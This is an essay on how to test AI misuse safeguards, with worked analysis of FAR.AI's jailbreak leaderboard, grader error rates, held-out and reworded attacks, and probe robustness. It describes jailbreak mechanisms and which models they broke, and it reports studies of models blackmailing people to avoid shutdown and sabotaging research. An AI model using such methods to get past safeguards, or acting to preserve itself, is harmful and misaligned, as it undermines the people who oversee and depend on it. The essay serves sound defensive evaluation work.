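It is a mistake to test with famous jailbreaks copied word for word, because companies patch the exact text. For this reason, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) wrote fresh versions of most public methods for *AI Security Leaderboard*, a test of leading models by the non-profit FAR.AI. They think new attacks can reuse a jailbreak's underlying mechanism but not its wording.

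Families are harder to separate when attacks combine several techniques, because two attacks with different cover stories may use the same encoding. Timm and colleagues measure the overlap between two attacks as the number of techniques they share divided by the number that appear in either, ignoring any technique that every attack in the set uses. Two attacks that use five techniques between them and share two have an overlap of 0.4. Timm and colleagues use this measure to avoid counting near-copies as separate discoveries, and a developer could also use it to find held-out attacks that are too similar to attacks in the training set.

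The attackers should know how the defence works. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving a red team (people whose job is to attack the system) advantages, because a real attacker may put in much more effort than the team does. The team could have full knowledge of the mitigations, or the developer could loosen the thresholds. The evidence for the claim is stronger if Heron still withstands the attacks when it blocks only scores above 0.8. But an attack that succeeds at 0.8 doesn't refute the claim unless it also succeeds at 0.7. The paper also advises keeping the red team separate from the people who build the mitigation, so that they don't share blind spots.

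Testers need more than access to the product. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) lets them use whatever a real novice could, including other AI models, black markets and a cash budget. If someone posts a working jailbreak online, testers should be able to find it as fast as an attacker would.

Testers also have to use the whole declared budget. If each of Heron's attackers gets two hours and none succeeds, the result supports only a claim about attackers with two hours. Testers took 30 hours to find the one serious vulnerability in the final version of Constitutional Classifiers.

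When testers have a limited number of attempts, the order matters. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) studies how to use the results of earlier attempts to choose the next attack from a fixed library. This is a sensible way to look for an attack that works, but the resulting success rate doesn't estimate the rate for the whole library, because the scheduler keeps choosing whatever has been working. Testers who also want that estimate should set aside some attempts for attacks drawn at random from the library.

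Automated search covers more ground than people can, but it shouldn't replace them, since people broke scenarios that Nasr and colleagues' search missed.

### Fixing the stopping rule

Testers should decide in advance when they will stop and how they will read each possible result. In the plan to test Heron against 59 attackers, no successes would support the 5% claim with 95% confidence. Seven or more would refute it, since that many would occur less than 3% of the time if the true rate were 5%. One to six would leave the claim unsettled.

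A developer who wants to allow for one success can plan for 93 attackers instead, which gives the same confidence. But the developer can't start with 59 and switch to 93 after seeing a success. If the true success rate were exactly 5%, the mitigation would pass about 7.5% of the time under that flexible rule, compared with 5% under either fixed plan.

The temptation to continue the count is probably greatest after a fix. Suppose attacker 40 succeeds, the company patches Heron, and the remaining 19 attackers fail. The count has to restart at zero when Heron is patched, because the patched version has faced only those 19 attackers and attacker 40 succeeded against the old one.

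### FAR.AI's leaderboard as a worked example

In July 2026 Timm and colleagues tested leading models from four companies and were unusually explicit about what the test covered. They collected 67 attack building blocks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online communities. Of these, 23 are core strategies that carry the harmful request, such as a role-play or a document with gaps to fill in. The rest modify an attack, for example by claiming false authority, encoding the text or sending a fixed follow-up message.

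The blocks can form more than 100 million valid combinations. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 at random and had one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. They wrote 360 harmful requests, or "attacker goals", 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half ask for dangerous technical detail without giving a reason, and the other half are openly malicious.

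Trying every combination on every request with four models would have taken over two million prompts, so they used three stages. They first tried each combination on eight requests in a domain and kept it if it worked on at least four. They then tried it on 24 new requests and kept it if it worked on at least half. Finally, they tried it on all 72 and counted it as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75%. A combination had to qualify separately for each model and domain.

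| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

These totals count a combination once if it was universal in any of the five domains. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, states that an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked across every domain cost $58. That is wrong, because neither Grok 4.5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro had a universal jailbreak in biology.

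The expert had half as many combinations as the random search but found far more jailbreaks. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in some domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. A tester who used only random combinations would have greatly underestimated how easily a skilled person could break either model.

However, the expert and the random search tended to do best on the same pairs of model and domain. Their success rates across the ten pairs had a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise made attacks on known weak points more effective but didn't uncover new kinds of weakness. But the expert had to use the same 67 blocks and spread the combinations evenly over the core strategies. Someone free to invent attacks might well have found other weaknesses.

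The two zeros are also more believable because the same attacks worked on two other models. If the attacks had been too garbled for any model to understand, every model would have scored zero. As a further check, the team sent each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of them, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none.

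### What the leaderboard leaves out

Timm and colleagues exclude "dynamic" attacks, which repeatedly query the target and adapt to its responses. Examples include GCG and Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a newer search that needs only the model's replies. Running such a search for every combination and request would have cost too much. However, they note that dynamic attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The omission therefore matters most for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

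They didn't test models as agents, or harms outside the five domains. They left open-weight models for a later edition. FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break one, according to the show notes for Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave.

The test also left out harmless requests, so the leaderboard can't show how much the filters inconvenience ordinary users. With no jailbreak involved, Anthropic's filters rejected all 360 harmful requests before Claude Fable 5 began to answer, which is a good result. But Gleave says that when he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system treated it as a biology question and moved him to another model.

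FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires that no known or easily found version of these attacks reliably elicit harmful help in the five domains. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fail this standard. But FAR.AI set that boundary, so whether the failures refute a claim by SpaceXAI or Google depends on what each company said about its own model.

Passing is weaker evidence, as Timm and colleagues say, and it will become weaker still. They shared an unredacted version with the companies before publication and encourage developers to generate training data from the building blocks. That should make models safer, but it also means that these 67 blocks are no longer held out. A future model will have to pass a test built from new blocks for the result to be as convincing.

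A new release needs its own test. Grok 4.5 had none of the ten biological jailbreaks that expert combinations had found in Grok 4.3, but in each of the other four domains it had about as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more.

For models released since the July test, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards. For chemical weapons, it was 1.4% with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% with Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. These numbers can't be compared directly with Grok's, which measure something else. If attempts were independent, at least one of 50 would succeed about 51% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 95% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data.

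### What zero successes prove

Suppose a fraction p of all possible attacks works, and testers draw n of them independently at random. The chance that all n fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If all n attacks fail, testers can therefore be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n.

For the 1,000 random combinations, the bound is 0.3%, which is a strong result about combinations drawn the same way. But 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000, so finding no working jailbreaks in the sample is compatible with a very large number existing outside it. An attacker needs only one of these and has no reason to choose combinations at random.

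The bound is also weaker for any particular type of attack. The random combinations were spread evenly over 23 core strategies, about 43 each, and zero in 43 gives a bound of 7%. No such bound applies to the 500 expert combinations, except perhaps as a prediction of how 500 more from the same person would do.

Testers can easily overstate n. If they try 20 jailbreaks on 50 requests each, they have 1,000 results, but a jailbreak that fails on one request will probably fail on the others. For a claim about jailbreaks, n is closer to 20, and the bound is 15% instead of 0.3%.

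Experts do break systems that hold up well against fixed attacks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK's AI Security Institute, Davies describes finding a number of attacks both with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and with Anthropic on Constitutional Classifiers. According to the show notes for Gleave's interview, a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

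### From zero successes to a price

FAR.AI states that if a universal jailbreak exists for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, finding it would cost more than about $14,000. This figure comes from the 3/n rule and an imagined attacker. The attacker draws combinations at random from FAR.AI's pool, tries each on eight requests, and drops it if fewer than four work. The attacker then tests each survivor on 103 requests, a number large enough to distinguish a success rate of 85% from one of 75% with conventional error rates. Leaving aside a correction for near-copies, the expected cost is:

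price per request × requests per combination × combinations tried before one works

The last factor is the size of the pool divided by the number of working combinations in it. When that number is zero, the cost would be infinite, so Timm and colleagues substitute three, the upper limit from the 3/n rule. The attacker then has to try a third of the pool on average, which gives an estimated cost of $14,200.

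Timm and colleagues write, with 95% confidence, that an attacker "will have to spend at least" this much, but that is true only on average. If 0.3% of combinations worked, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one among the first 100, for less than a third of the expected cost.

The $14,200 bound is also hard to reconcile with the formula. Timm and colleagues give the same figure for a second attacker who skips the quick screen and tests every combination on 103 requests. Against a model that blocks nearly everything, the screening attacker should pay for only about eight requests per combination, so the bound should be roughly 13 times lower, or about $1,100. The models would still rank in the same order, but the advertised gap of "over a hundredfold" between the best and worst might not hold.

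The real cost could be higher or lower. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, pays nothing for labour and never loses an account, which makes it too low. But it also assumes that the attacker doesn't learn from failures, get tips from other people or adapt attacks to the target, and an attacker who did any of these things could spend much less. The figure is useful for comparing models under one procedure, but Timm and colleagues say that it isn't an absolute price for attackers without their tools.

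### How grading errors change the result

There were several hundred thousand answers, too many for people to read, so a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded them. It scored each one on whether the answer complied, whether it addressed the attacker's request, and how much of a list of harmful details it contained. An answer counted as a success only if it passed all three checks, the last two of which exclude harmless replies.

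FAR.AI staff then labelled 600 answers by hand. The grader had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the answers that were not real jailbreaks (false positives) and missed 23.6% of those that were (false negatives). If t is the true success rate, the rate the grader reports will be, on average:

m = t × (1 − 0.236) + (1 − t) × 0.023

A jailbreak that truly works on 80% of requests would score about 62%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. A jailbreak would have to work on 98% of requests to average 75%. If the errors were independent, the 80% jailbreak would pass all three stages only about 1% of the time. The reported counts are therefore probably too low, as Timm and colleagues acknowledge. False positives can't explain the counts, because their 2.3% rate is far below the 75% threshold.

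In biology the grader missed a third of real jailbreaks, so a jailbreak that worked every time would average only 67%. This may partly explain some of the zeros in biology, but it can't fully explain them, because ten biological jailbreaks against Grok 4.3 cleared the same bar. There is also separate evidence that biology is better defended, since without any jailbreak, Google's and SpaceXAI's filters rejected at least 80% of the biological requests but hardly any about explosives.

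False positives matter more when the true attack success rate is low. A perfect mitigation would appear to have an attack success rate of 2.3% with this grader, which would wrongly count against a claim of "at most 2%". When a grader flags few successes, people should read all of them.

For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Timm and colleagues chose roughly equal numbers of answers that the grader had flagged and not flagged. This is a good way to find both kinds of error, but it makes the 23.6% miss rate depend on the mix of answers chosen. Of the 206 unflagged answers from these two models, 58 (28%) were real jailbreaks. If the grader flagged 10% of answers in a full run, and the same 28% of the rest were real jailbreaks, the true success rate would be about 35% and the grader would miss 72% of the jailbreaks. Anyone applying published error rates to a new run should first adjust for the share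 of answers flagged.

The hand-labelled set also included nothing from Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.5. It included 200 answers from the older Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, none of which was a real jailbreak. By the 3/n rule, the true jailbreak rate for similar answers from those two models is at most about 1.5%, but the grader's miss rate on them is still unknown.

After the first round of labelling, reviewers who couldn't see the earlier verdicts rechecked the 84 answers on which the grader and the humans disagreed. This lowered the miss rate from 28.5% to 23.6%. Rechecking only the disagreements can lower the error rates but not raise them, because it never finds cases in which the grader and the humans were both wrong. Reviewers should also recheck a random sample of the agreements in the same way.

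Finally, nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. The labellers were experts in red-teaming, not chemistry or biology, so "success" means a detailed answer on the right subject, which is a looser criterion than Heron's. Gleave cites one group that found that jailbreaks lowered a model's accuracy by up to 92% on maths questions it had been trained to refuse, and a newer study that found almost no loss in recent leading models. He advises against relying on bad answers for safety, which seems right, but a claim about practical help still needs subject experts to grade the answers.

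### Signs of a weak test

A reader can often spot a weak test from the published description, even without access to the attacks:

- *The budget is tiny.* Divide the total hours by the number of attackers and compare the result with the coverage statement. If the success rate was still rising when the testers stopped, the final figure mostly reflects where they stopped.
- *The attacks are generic.* The report lists well-known attacks at their default settings and describes no changes made after the testers learned how the defence works.
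- *The same prompts appear in tuning and testing,* even if the developer used them only to choose a blocking threshold.
- *The attacks never work on anything,* even a model without the mitigation.
- *The grader has no published error rates,* or has them only for models that fail in different ways from the one under test.

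## Choosing tests outside the boundary

Even if Heron passes every test in its plan, a buyer may want to know how it performs in Polish or against three attackers working together. Heron's coverage statement excludes both cases, so failures there wouldn't refute the claim. They could still matter a great deal, and testers can use the statement to decide where to look for them.

### One change at a time

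Testers can get at least one outside test from each line of the statement. They change that line and keep the rest of the set-up, including the questions and graders, as close as possible to the inside test.

| Element | Inside coverage | Outside test |
|---|---|---|
| Language | English or Spanish | Conversations in Polish, or switching between Polish and English |
| Medium | Typed text | A photographed question, to check that the chatbot really rejects images |
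| Conversation length | Up to 50 user messages | 100 messages, then 200 |
| Harm | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attacker's goal | At least 8 of 10 answers | One answer |
| Budget | 40 hours | 80 hours, then 160 |
| Access | The chatbot's replies | The replies and Heron's scores |
| Attacker | One person with a biology degree | A team of three |

The table omits attack families because Heron's statement covers any attack its attackers can think of. Trying a new family on Heron is therefore a test inside the boundary. If a statement covers only certain families, testers should try the others early.

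Changing one element of a test at a time makes a failure easier to explain. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han et al., 2024) changed two. Developers had mostly tested their defences against automated attacks sent in a single message, while Li and colleagues used human attackers who could send several. For each of 240 requests, experienced red-teamers had a chat window and up to 30 minutes each to get a harmful answer. Against three open defences, their success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined.

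The study showed that the earlier tests had missed a lot, but not whether this was because the attackers were human or because they could send several messages. About 92% of the successful jailbreaks used more than one message. That suggests the extra messages mattered, although people who can send several may do so even when one would have been enough. Li and colleagues suggest limiting people to one message in future work, which would separate the two effects.

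Once testers have results for single changes, they should try some in pairs. Suppose 5% of attackers succeed inside coverage, 10% when they use Polish, and 10% when they have longer conversations. If the effects added up, 15% would succeed with both. A result of 40% would mean that each change makes the other more dangerous. The eight elements form 28 pairs, too many for most budgets, so testers should start with pairs of changes that an attacker can easily combine and pairs in which each change raised the success rate by itself.

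### What to test first

Testers can rank the candidates by how much harm a success would do, how likely someone is to try it and succeed, and what resources the attacker would need. Switching languages ranks high for Heron because it can do as much harm as an attack in English, and many people can do it for free. A well-equipped laboratory team could do even more harm, but few attackers have one. Getting a single answer is easy, but the company judges that it adds little to what a library offers.

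These are rough judgements, and multiplying invented scores wouldn't make them more precise. Writing a sentence of reasoning for each candidate is more useful because others can then disagree with it. Exclusions that the company made only because it couldn't afford the tests deserve extra attention. Published lists of omissions, such as FAR.AI's for its leaderboard, can suggest more candidates.

Very cheap tests can skip the ranking. Checking whether the chatbot accepts a photograph takes a minute.

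### Prompts unlike the training data

Few published defences have a coverage statement, so most studies measure how a defence handles material unlike its training data. Training data sets a different boundary from a coverage statement, but the results give some idea of how quickly performance can fall.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes to tell attacks from harmless prompts, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The usual test mixes the datasets and sets aside a random share of the prompts. On that test, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996. AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

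Fomin then left out one dataset at a time, trained the probe on the others and tested it on the missing one. The AUC fell to 0.912, so the probe ranked about 9% of pairs wrongly instead of 0.4%. Across four models, the AUC fell by 8 to 16.5 points.

A likely reason is that prompts from one dataset tend to share a format or style, which a classifier can learn instead of what attacks have in common. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless prompts, so a classifier that recognises one of these datasets can label its prompts correctly. A separate classifier could identify the source dataset from the model's activations 89% of the time. Still, removing the most suspicious features hardly changed the results, and Fomin doesn't claim that these features cause the gap.

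The size of the drop was also hard to predict. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.7% on one dataset and from 94.5% to 69.1% on another. When Fomin held out a set of instructions planted in tool results, the probe for Llama detected 98.9% of them, while the probe for the smallest model detected none.

In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller effect when they held out one type of jailbreak at a time. Their best classifier missed 1.7% of jailbreaks when trained on every type, and between 0% and 8% of a type it hadn't trained on. It did worst on appeals to ethics, which were the least like the other types. It caught every jailbreak of two types that were similar to types in the training data.

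This is good evidence that a classifier can recognise a new variation on a familiar idea. But the held-out jailbreaks came from the same collections as the others, so the classifier may have benefited from the shared habits that worried Fomin. Hawkins and colleagues also labelled most of the jailbreaks by type using software that was a little over 80% accurate, so some examples of each held-out type probably stayed in the training data.

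A stricter test would hold out the source and the family together. Fomin retrained the classifier for every dataset, but the stricter test doesn't require that. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) uses less compute by training on four sources and testing on five others.

Writing new prompts avoids the problem of shared sources, but a comparison can still mislead if the new set has a different mix of harmful and harmless prompts. In Young's test of safeguard classifiers, over a third of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. The accuracy of LlamaGuard-3-8B fell from 51.1% on the public prompts to 24.8% on the new ones, and nearly all of that fall came from the different mix rather than from unfamiliar attacks. This classifier lets most prompts through, so it scores well on harmless prompts and badly on attacks in both sets. Young's totals imply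 that it caught about 22% of the public attacks and 19% of the new ones, assuming that it handled the ten new harmless prompts as well as the public harmless ones.

By the same calculation, Qwen3Guard-8B fell from about 91% to 30%, so its problem was real. But Young wrote the new prompts and may have favoured styles that seemed likely to work, so the 30% is an estimate for attacks like Young's rather than for unfamiliar attacks in general.

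### The same attack in other words

A much smaller change is to reword an attack without changing its aim. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) tested simple defences on small programs that stood in for chatbots. One defence was a filter that refused any message matching at least one of eight text patterns. Maiorano first ran 17 fixed probes based on a list of security risks for language-model applications by OWASP, a security organisation. With the filter on, none of them produced a jailbreak or leaked the system message.

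In a wider set of attacks, the same filter blocked 4 of 20 jailbreaks. Gemini 2.5 Flash then reworded each jailbreak five times, and the filter blocked 5 of the 100 new versions. The filter also blocked 2 of 8 attempts to extract the system message, but none of the 40 reworded versions.

The filter was therefore already failing before the rewording, though the two runs aren't directly comparable because the first counted signs of a successful attack and the second counted blocked messages. The effect of rewording was also almost inevitable, because the filter matched trigger words and Maiorano told Gemini to avoid the original ones. A better classifier might do much better. Still, the filter's perfect score on the eight fixed probes for jailbreaks and system-message leaks revealed neither problem.

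Maiorano also concludes, on weak evidence, that usage limits resist rewording. When the tester sent messages slowly enough to stay under the rate limit, the program with usage limits blocked 0% of the original attacks and 0% of the reworded ones, so rewording could not have lowered the block rate.

In the first run, the rate limit also hid an unrelated weakness. It cut off a sequence of probes before the step that leaked private data, so the leak seemed to be fixed. If the operator later raised the limit for paying customers, the leak could return. Testers should run some tests outside the boundary slowly enough to avoid such limits, and report that they did so.

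### Harmless requests beyond the boundary

The rate of wrong refusals can change just as much outside the boundary. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested probes that detect requests for help with cyber attacks. They trained most of the probes without any long prompts, then tested them on prompts padded with large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table gives the results for four of the probes.

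| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| The design chosen for further tests | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

The four perform similarly on short prompts. On long ones, MultiMax caught every attack but also flagged four in five harmless prompts, while the first attention probe flagged no harmless prompts but missed most of the attacks. A tester who tried only one kind of prompt would have picked whichever of these two did best on it, without seeing its errors on the other kind.

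The designs explain much of this. An attention probe takes a weighted average over the whole prompt, so a large amount of code can dilute a short harmful request. MultiMax uses the highest scores anywhere in the prompt, and a longer prompt probably creates more chances for a high score.

Training on long prompts solved the problem but made training 22 times as expensive. The chosen probe did nearly as well without it. But the probe handled some other changes less well, missing 42% of attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories and 26% of attacks spread over several turns, even though its training data included such conversations. Multi-turn attacks surprised developers in 2024 and were still harder to catch in 2026, when they had become ordinary training material.

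Moving away from the training data doesn't always make a classifier worse. The same probe missed 2.4% of short attacks modified with known jailbreaks, compared with 8.6% of the plain ones, perhaps because the jailbreaks themselves looked suspicious. Kramár and colleagues report no test that combined a jailbreak with a long prompt, so their combined effect is unknown. They also went straight from short prompts to extremely long ones, so it's hard to tell at what length the first attention probe begins to fail.

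Ordinary material can cause trouble too. Fomin's probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of emails from the American energy company Enron when it had trained on other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it hadn't. (The two figures come from different samples of the emails.)

For Heron, testers should ask harmless questions in Polish as well as harmful ones. The chatbot is supposed to decline all biology questions in Polish, which is already a serious loss for a Polish biology student. If it also declines questions about cooking or allergies, the exclusion affects many more people than the company intended.

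### More attempts and longer conversations

In Jain and colleagues' 15-round benchmark, the attacker can learn from each reply, while the agent starts every round with no memory of the last. Their full paper covers 945 such contests. In the first round, the attackers never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and succeeded 1.0% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. By round 15 the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and they were still rising. (The 8.3–19.0% range quoted earlier comes from the conference abstract by Jain and colleagues.)

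Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers chose scenarios. They revised candidates to favour ones in which attacks could succeed over several rounds, so the first-round rate might be higher in a less selective test.

Nasr and colleagues' re-test left open whether attackers benefit from adapting or just from trying more often. A separate experiment tested this in three scenarios. An attacker limited to 15 attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 contests when it could see its earlier attempts and the replies, and in none of 36 when it couldn't. In these scenarios, repeated attempts were of little use to an attacker that couldn't learn from them.

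Testers also need to say whether "more turns" means a longer conversation or more conversations. In another experiment, attacks succeeded in 31 of 54 contests when the agent started afresh each time, but in 17 of 54 when it remembered the earlier rounds. Sending Heron's chatbot 200 messages in one conversation is therefore a different test from starting 200 conversations, and the single long conversation could be safer.

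### When training improves only the test

Training harder against one attack can weaken a defence against others. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) showed this for image classifiers in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. They trained the classifiers on images with small pixel changes and reserved six other kinds of alteration for testing, including simulated fog and snow. They scored the results on a scale where 100 roughly matches the best result from training on the tested attack itself.

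One classifier trained on pixel changes scored 72.1 against them and 42.3 against the reserved attacks. Training on pixel changes eight times as large raised the first score to 88.1 but lowered the second to 31.8. A developer who looked only at the first score would have chosen the larger changes and got a classifier that did worse against the reserved attacks. Both versions of the training still helped outside the boundary, since an ordinary classifier scored 14.0 on the reserved attacks.

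Kang and colleagues asked developers not to train on the six reserved attacks and acknowledged that these weren't exhaustive. Researchers have since applied the same idea to language, as in the held-out datasets and jailbreak types described above.

The problem also affects training that shapes a model's own conduct. Anthropic had found that models in fictional workplaces sometimes blackmailed people to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this kind of behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. In their three tests, the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

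Training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced misbehaviour to 15%. Misbehaviour fell to about 3% when the responses explained the ethical reasons better, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of that data. But this kind of training didn't improve results on separate automated audits that looked for bad behaviour in other situations.

Another dataset contained conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. It resembled the test much less but produced the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also did best overall on the separate audit.

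The two datasets would look equally good on the test alone. The audit revealed a difference because its situations were unlike those in the first dataset. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on dilemmas like the test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

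The advice dataset was the best of its kind that the team developed, and the audit was Anthropic's own, so an outside group might find a smaller advantage. Kutasov and colleagues also think direct training is sensible for narrow problems, such as a particular jailbreak. That seems right, provided the developer then uses a different test to check whether anything broader has improved.

### Whether the choice is arbitrary

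Averaging the results of tests outside a boundary is hard to justify, because the possible conditions are endless and any selection of them can seem arbitrary. Nobody knows how much weight to give a test in Polish compared with one with a team of three attackers, so an overall "outside success rate" would mostly reflect which tests the testers happened to include.

Some selections of tests are better than others. A coverage statement has a limited number of lines, so testers can change each one at least once. Attackers also have limited time and money, so testing a quick, inexpensive route to a serious harm is more useful than testing prompts in Latin.

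A failed test shows that a weakness exists, and testing in steps can show roughly where it begins. Running the same tests on two versions of a mitigation shows which one handles those conditions better. A pass is much weaker evidence, since good results in Polish don't establish how the mitigation performs in Hungarian. A catalogue such as Iyer and colleagues' matrix of attacks can at least reveal kinds of attack that nobody chose to test.

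Random selection allows a slightly stronger conclusion. If testers list 300 attacks outside the boundary, try 30 chosen at random and find that none works, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 10% of the list would work. This estimate doesn't cover attacks the testers didn't think to list.

The larger danger is that someone chooses the tests after seeing the results. Suppose Heron would fail 10 of 20 possible outside tests. A company that had tried all 20 could publish five passes and describe them truthfully. If an independent group drew five at random and announced them before anyone had run any of the 20, Heron would have a 1.6% chance of passing all five.

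Registering the choice of tests in advance also protects the company, because a critic could otherwise try a hundred attacks and publish only the two that worked. The company should be able to object that a test is illegal or impossible to run, but the group should publish the objection along with the results.

Maiorano fixed the 17 probes and the predictions before seeing the first results. One of the three predictions was only partly correct, and readers can see that nobody rewrote it afterwards. Testers will still find things they hadn't planned to look for, and they should label these findings as exploratory and repeat the tests with fresh attempts. Jain and colleagues did this after attackers extracted a secret from Claude Opus 4.6 in 9 of 15 contests. In a larger run, attackers succeeded in 30 of 60, a rate a little lower but still far above those for the other two models.

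### Sealed reserves and retirement

Outside tests become less useful over time. If Heron fails in long conversations, the company will probably train it on long conversations and then extend the claim to 200 messages, which brings those tests inside the boundary. Even if the company doesn't extend the claim, the attacks will no longer be unfamiliar to Heron when the company repeats the tests.

Publication can have the same effect. Li and colleagues released a dataset of 537 successful conversations, after removing sensitive material, to help others build better defences. Any developer who trains on them needs new conversations for testing.

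A test can also become unreliable without anyone training on it, if it is used to choose between versions of a mitigation. If 20 versions each let through 10% of attacks, there is about an even chance that at least one of them lets through no more than one attack on a test of 50. A company that releases that version and reports its score will claim a rate of 2% or less when the true rate is 10%. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points, and avoided this problem by using separate data to choose among the results.

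Even a recent benchmark may no longer distinguish the leading models well. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites an analysis of 60 widely used AI benchmarks. In 29 of them, the leading models' scores had become so close that the test had largely stopped distinguishing them. This was true of 54.5% of the benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% of those less than two years old. Some of this is real progress, so close scores alone don't prove that developers trained on the questions.

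An independent group can prepare for this by writing more tests than it needs at first. For Heron, a workable plan might be:

- Write 300 outside tests, divide them at random into six sealed batches of 50, and publish a cryptographic hash of each batch.
- Open one batch for each major release, and tell the company only how many attacks succeeded for each element changed.
- Retire a batch once the company has seen the individual tests, trained on close copies or used the score to choose between versions, and in any case after a year.
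- Run the latest retired batch again alongside the next fresh one.

The last step compares Heron's results on the retired and fresh batches to measure how much less reliable the old tests have become with use. Because the group divided the tests at random, the batches should be about equally difficult. If Heron stops 49 of the 50 attacks in the retired batch but only 40 of the 50 in the fresh one, the company has probably fitted Heron to the old tests.

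Keeping a reserve sealed is harder with a hosted model, because every test passes through the company's servers. The company would have to agree to keep the tests out of its training data and away from the staff who develop Heron. Without that agreement, the group should treat each batch as open from its first run.

Besides recorded attacks, the group's reserve should include sealed goals, scenarios and instructions that attackers can use to search for weaknesses in whatever version the company releases. In tests by Jain and colleagues, attacks that had worked succeeded 67% of the time when replayed against the same model but only 12% of the time against a different one. A new model could therefore withstand an old collection of attacks and still be easy to break.

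## Reporting the two sets of results

Once testers have results from both sides of the boundary, a company may be tempted to combine them. Suppose attacks on some defence succeed 2% of the time inside its coverage and 60% of the time outside it. The combined figure is

pooled rate = w × inside rate + (1 − w) × outside rate

where w is the share of tests that fall inside coverage. If 95% of them do, the pooled rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 60%, or 4.9%. If half of them do, it is 31%. The defence is the same in both cases, and only the mix of tests has changed.

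A pooled rate can even improve while the defence gets worse. Suppose testers split their attacks on version 1 evenly and get 31%. In version 2 the rates rise to 4% inside and 70% outside, but this time 95% of the tests are inside coverage. The pooled rate falls to 7.3%. (Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.)

If w is set to the share of real attacks that fall inside coverage, the pooled figure predicts what the operator will see only while that share stays the same. Attackers, unlike the weather a vehicle meets, can move to where the defence is weak, and the real rate could then climb from 4.9% towards 60% without any change to the product.

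### One average over 19 attacks

Real defences can have similarly large differences. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 jailbreak defences against 19 attack methods on Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. One defence, RA-LLM, removes parts of a prompt and checks what remains. Another, a perplexity filter, rejects text to which a language model assigns a low probability. The table gives attack success rates for eight of the attacks and averages over all 19.

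| Attack | Mechanism | No defence | RA-LLM | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAV | Guided by the model's own activations | 69% | 1% | 48% |
| GCG | A string found with the model's gradients | 58% | 2% | 3% |
| PAIR | Another model rewrites the prompt | 74% | 3% | 53% |
| Morpheus | An AI attacker adapts over many turns | 77% | 5% | 55% |
| Cipher | Encoding | 17% | 17% | 10% |
| Random Search | A string found by trial and error | 67% | 22% | 25% |
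| Past tense | Rewording | 54% | 35% | 36% |
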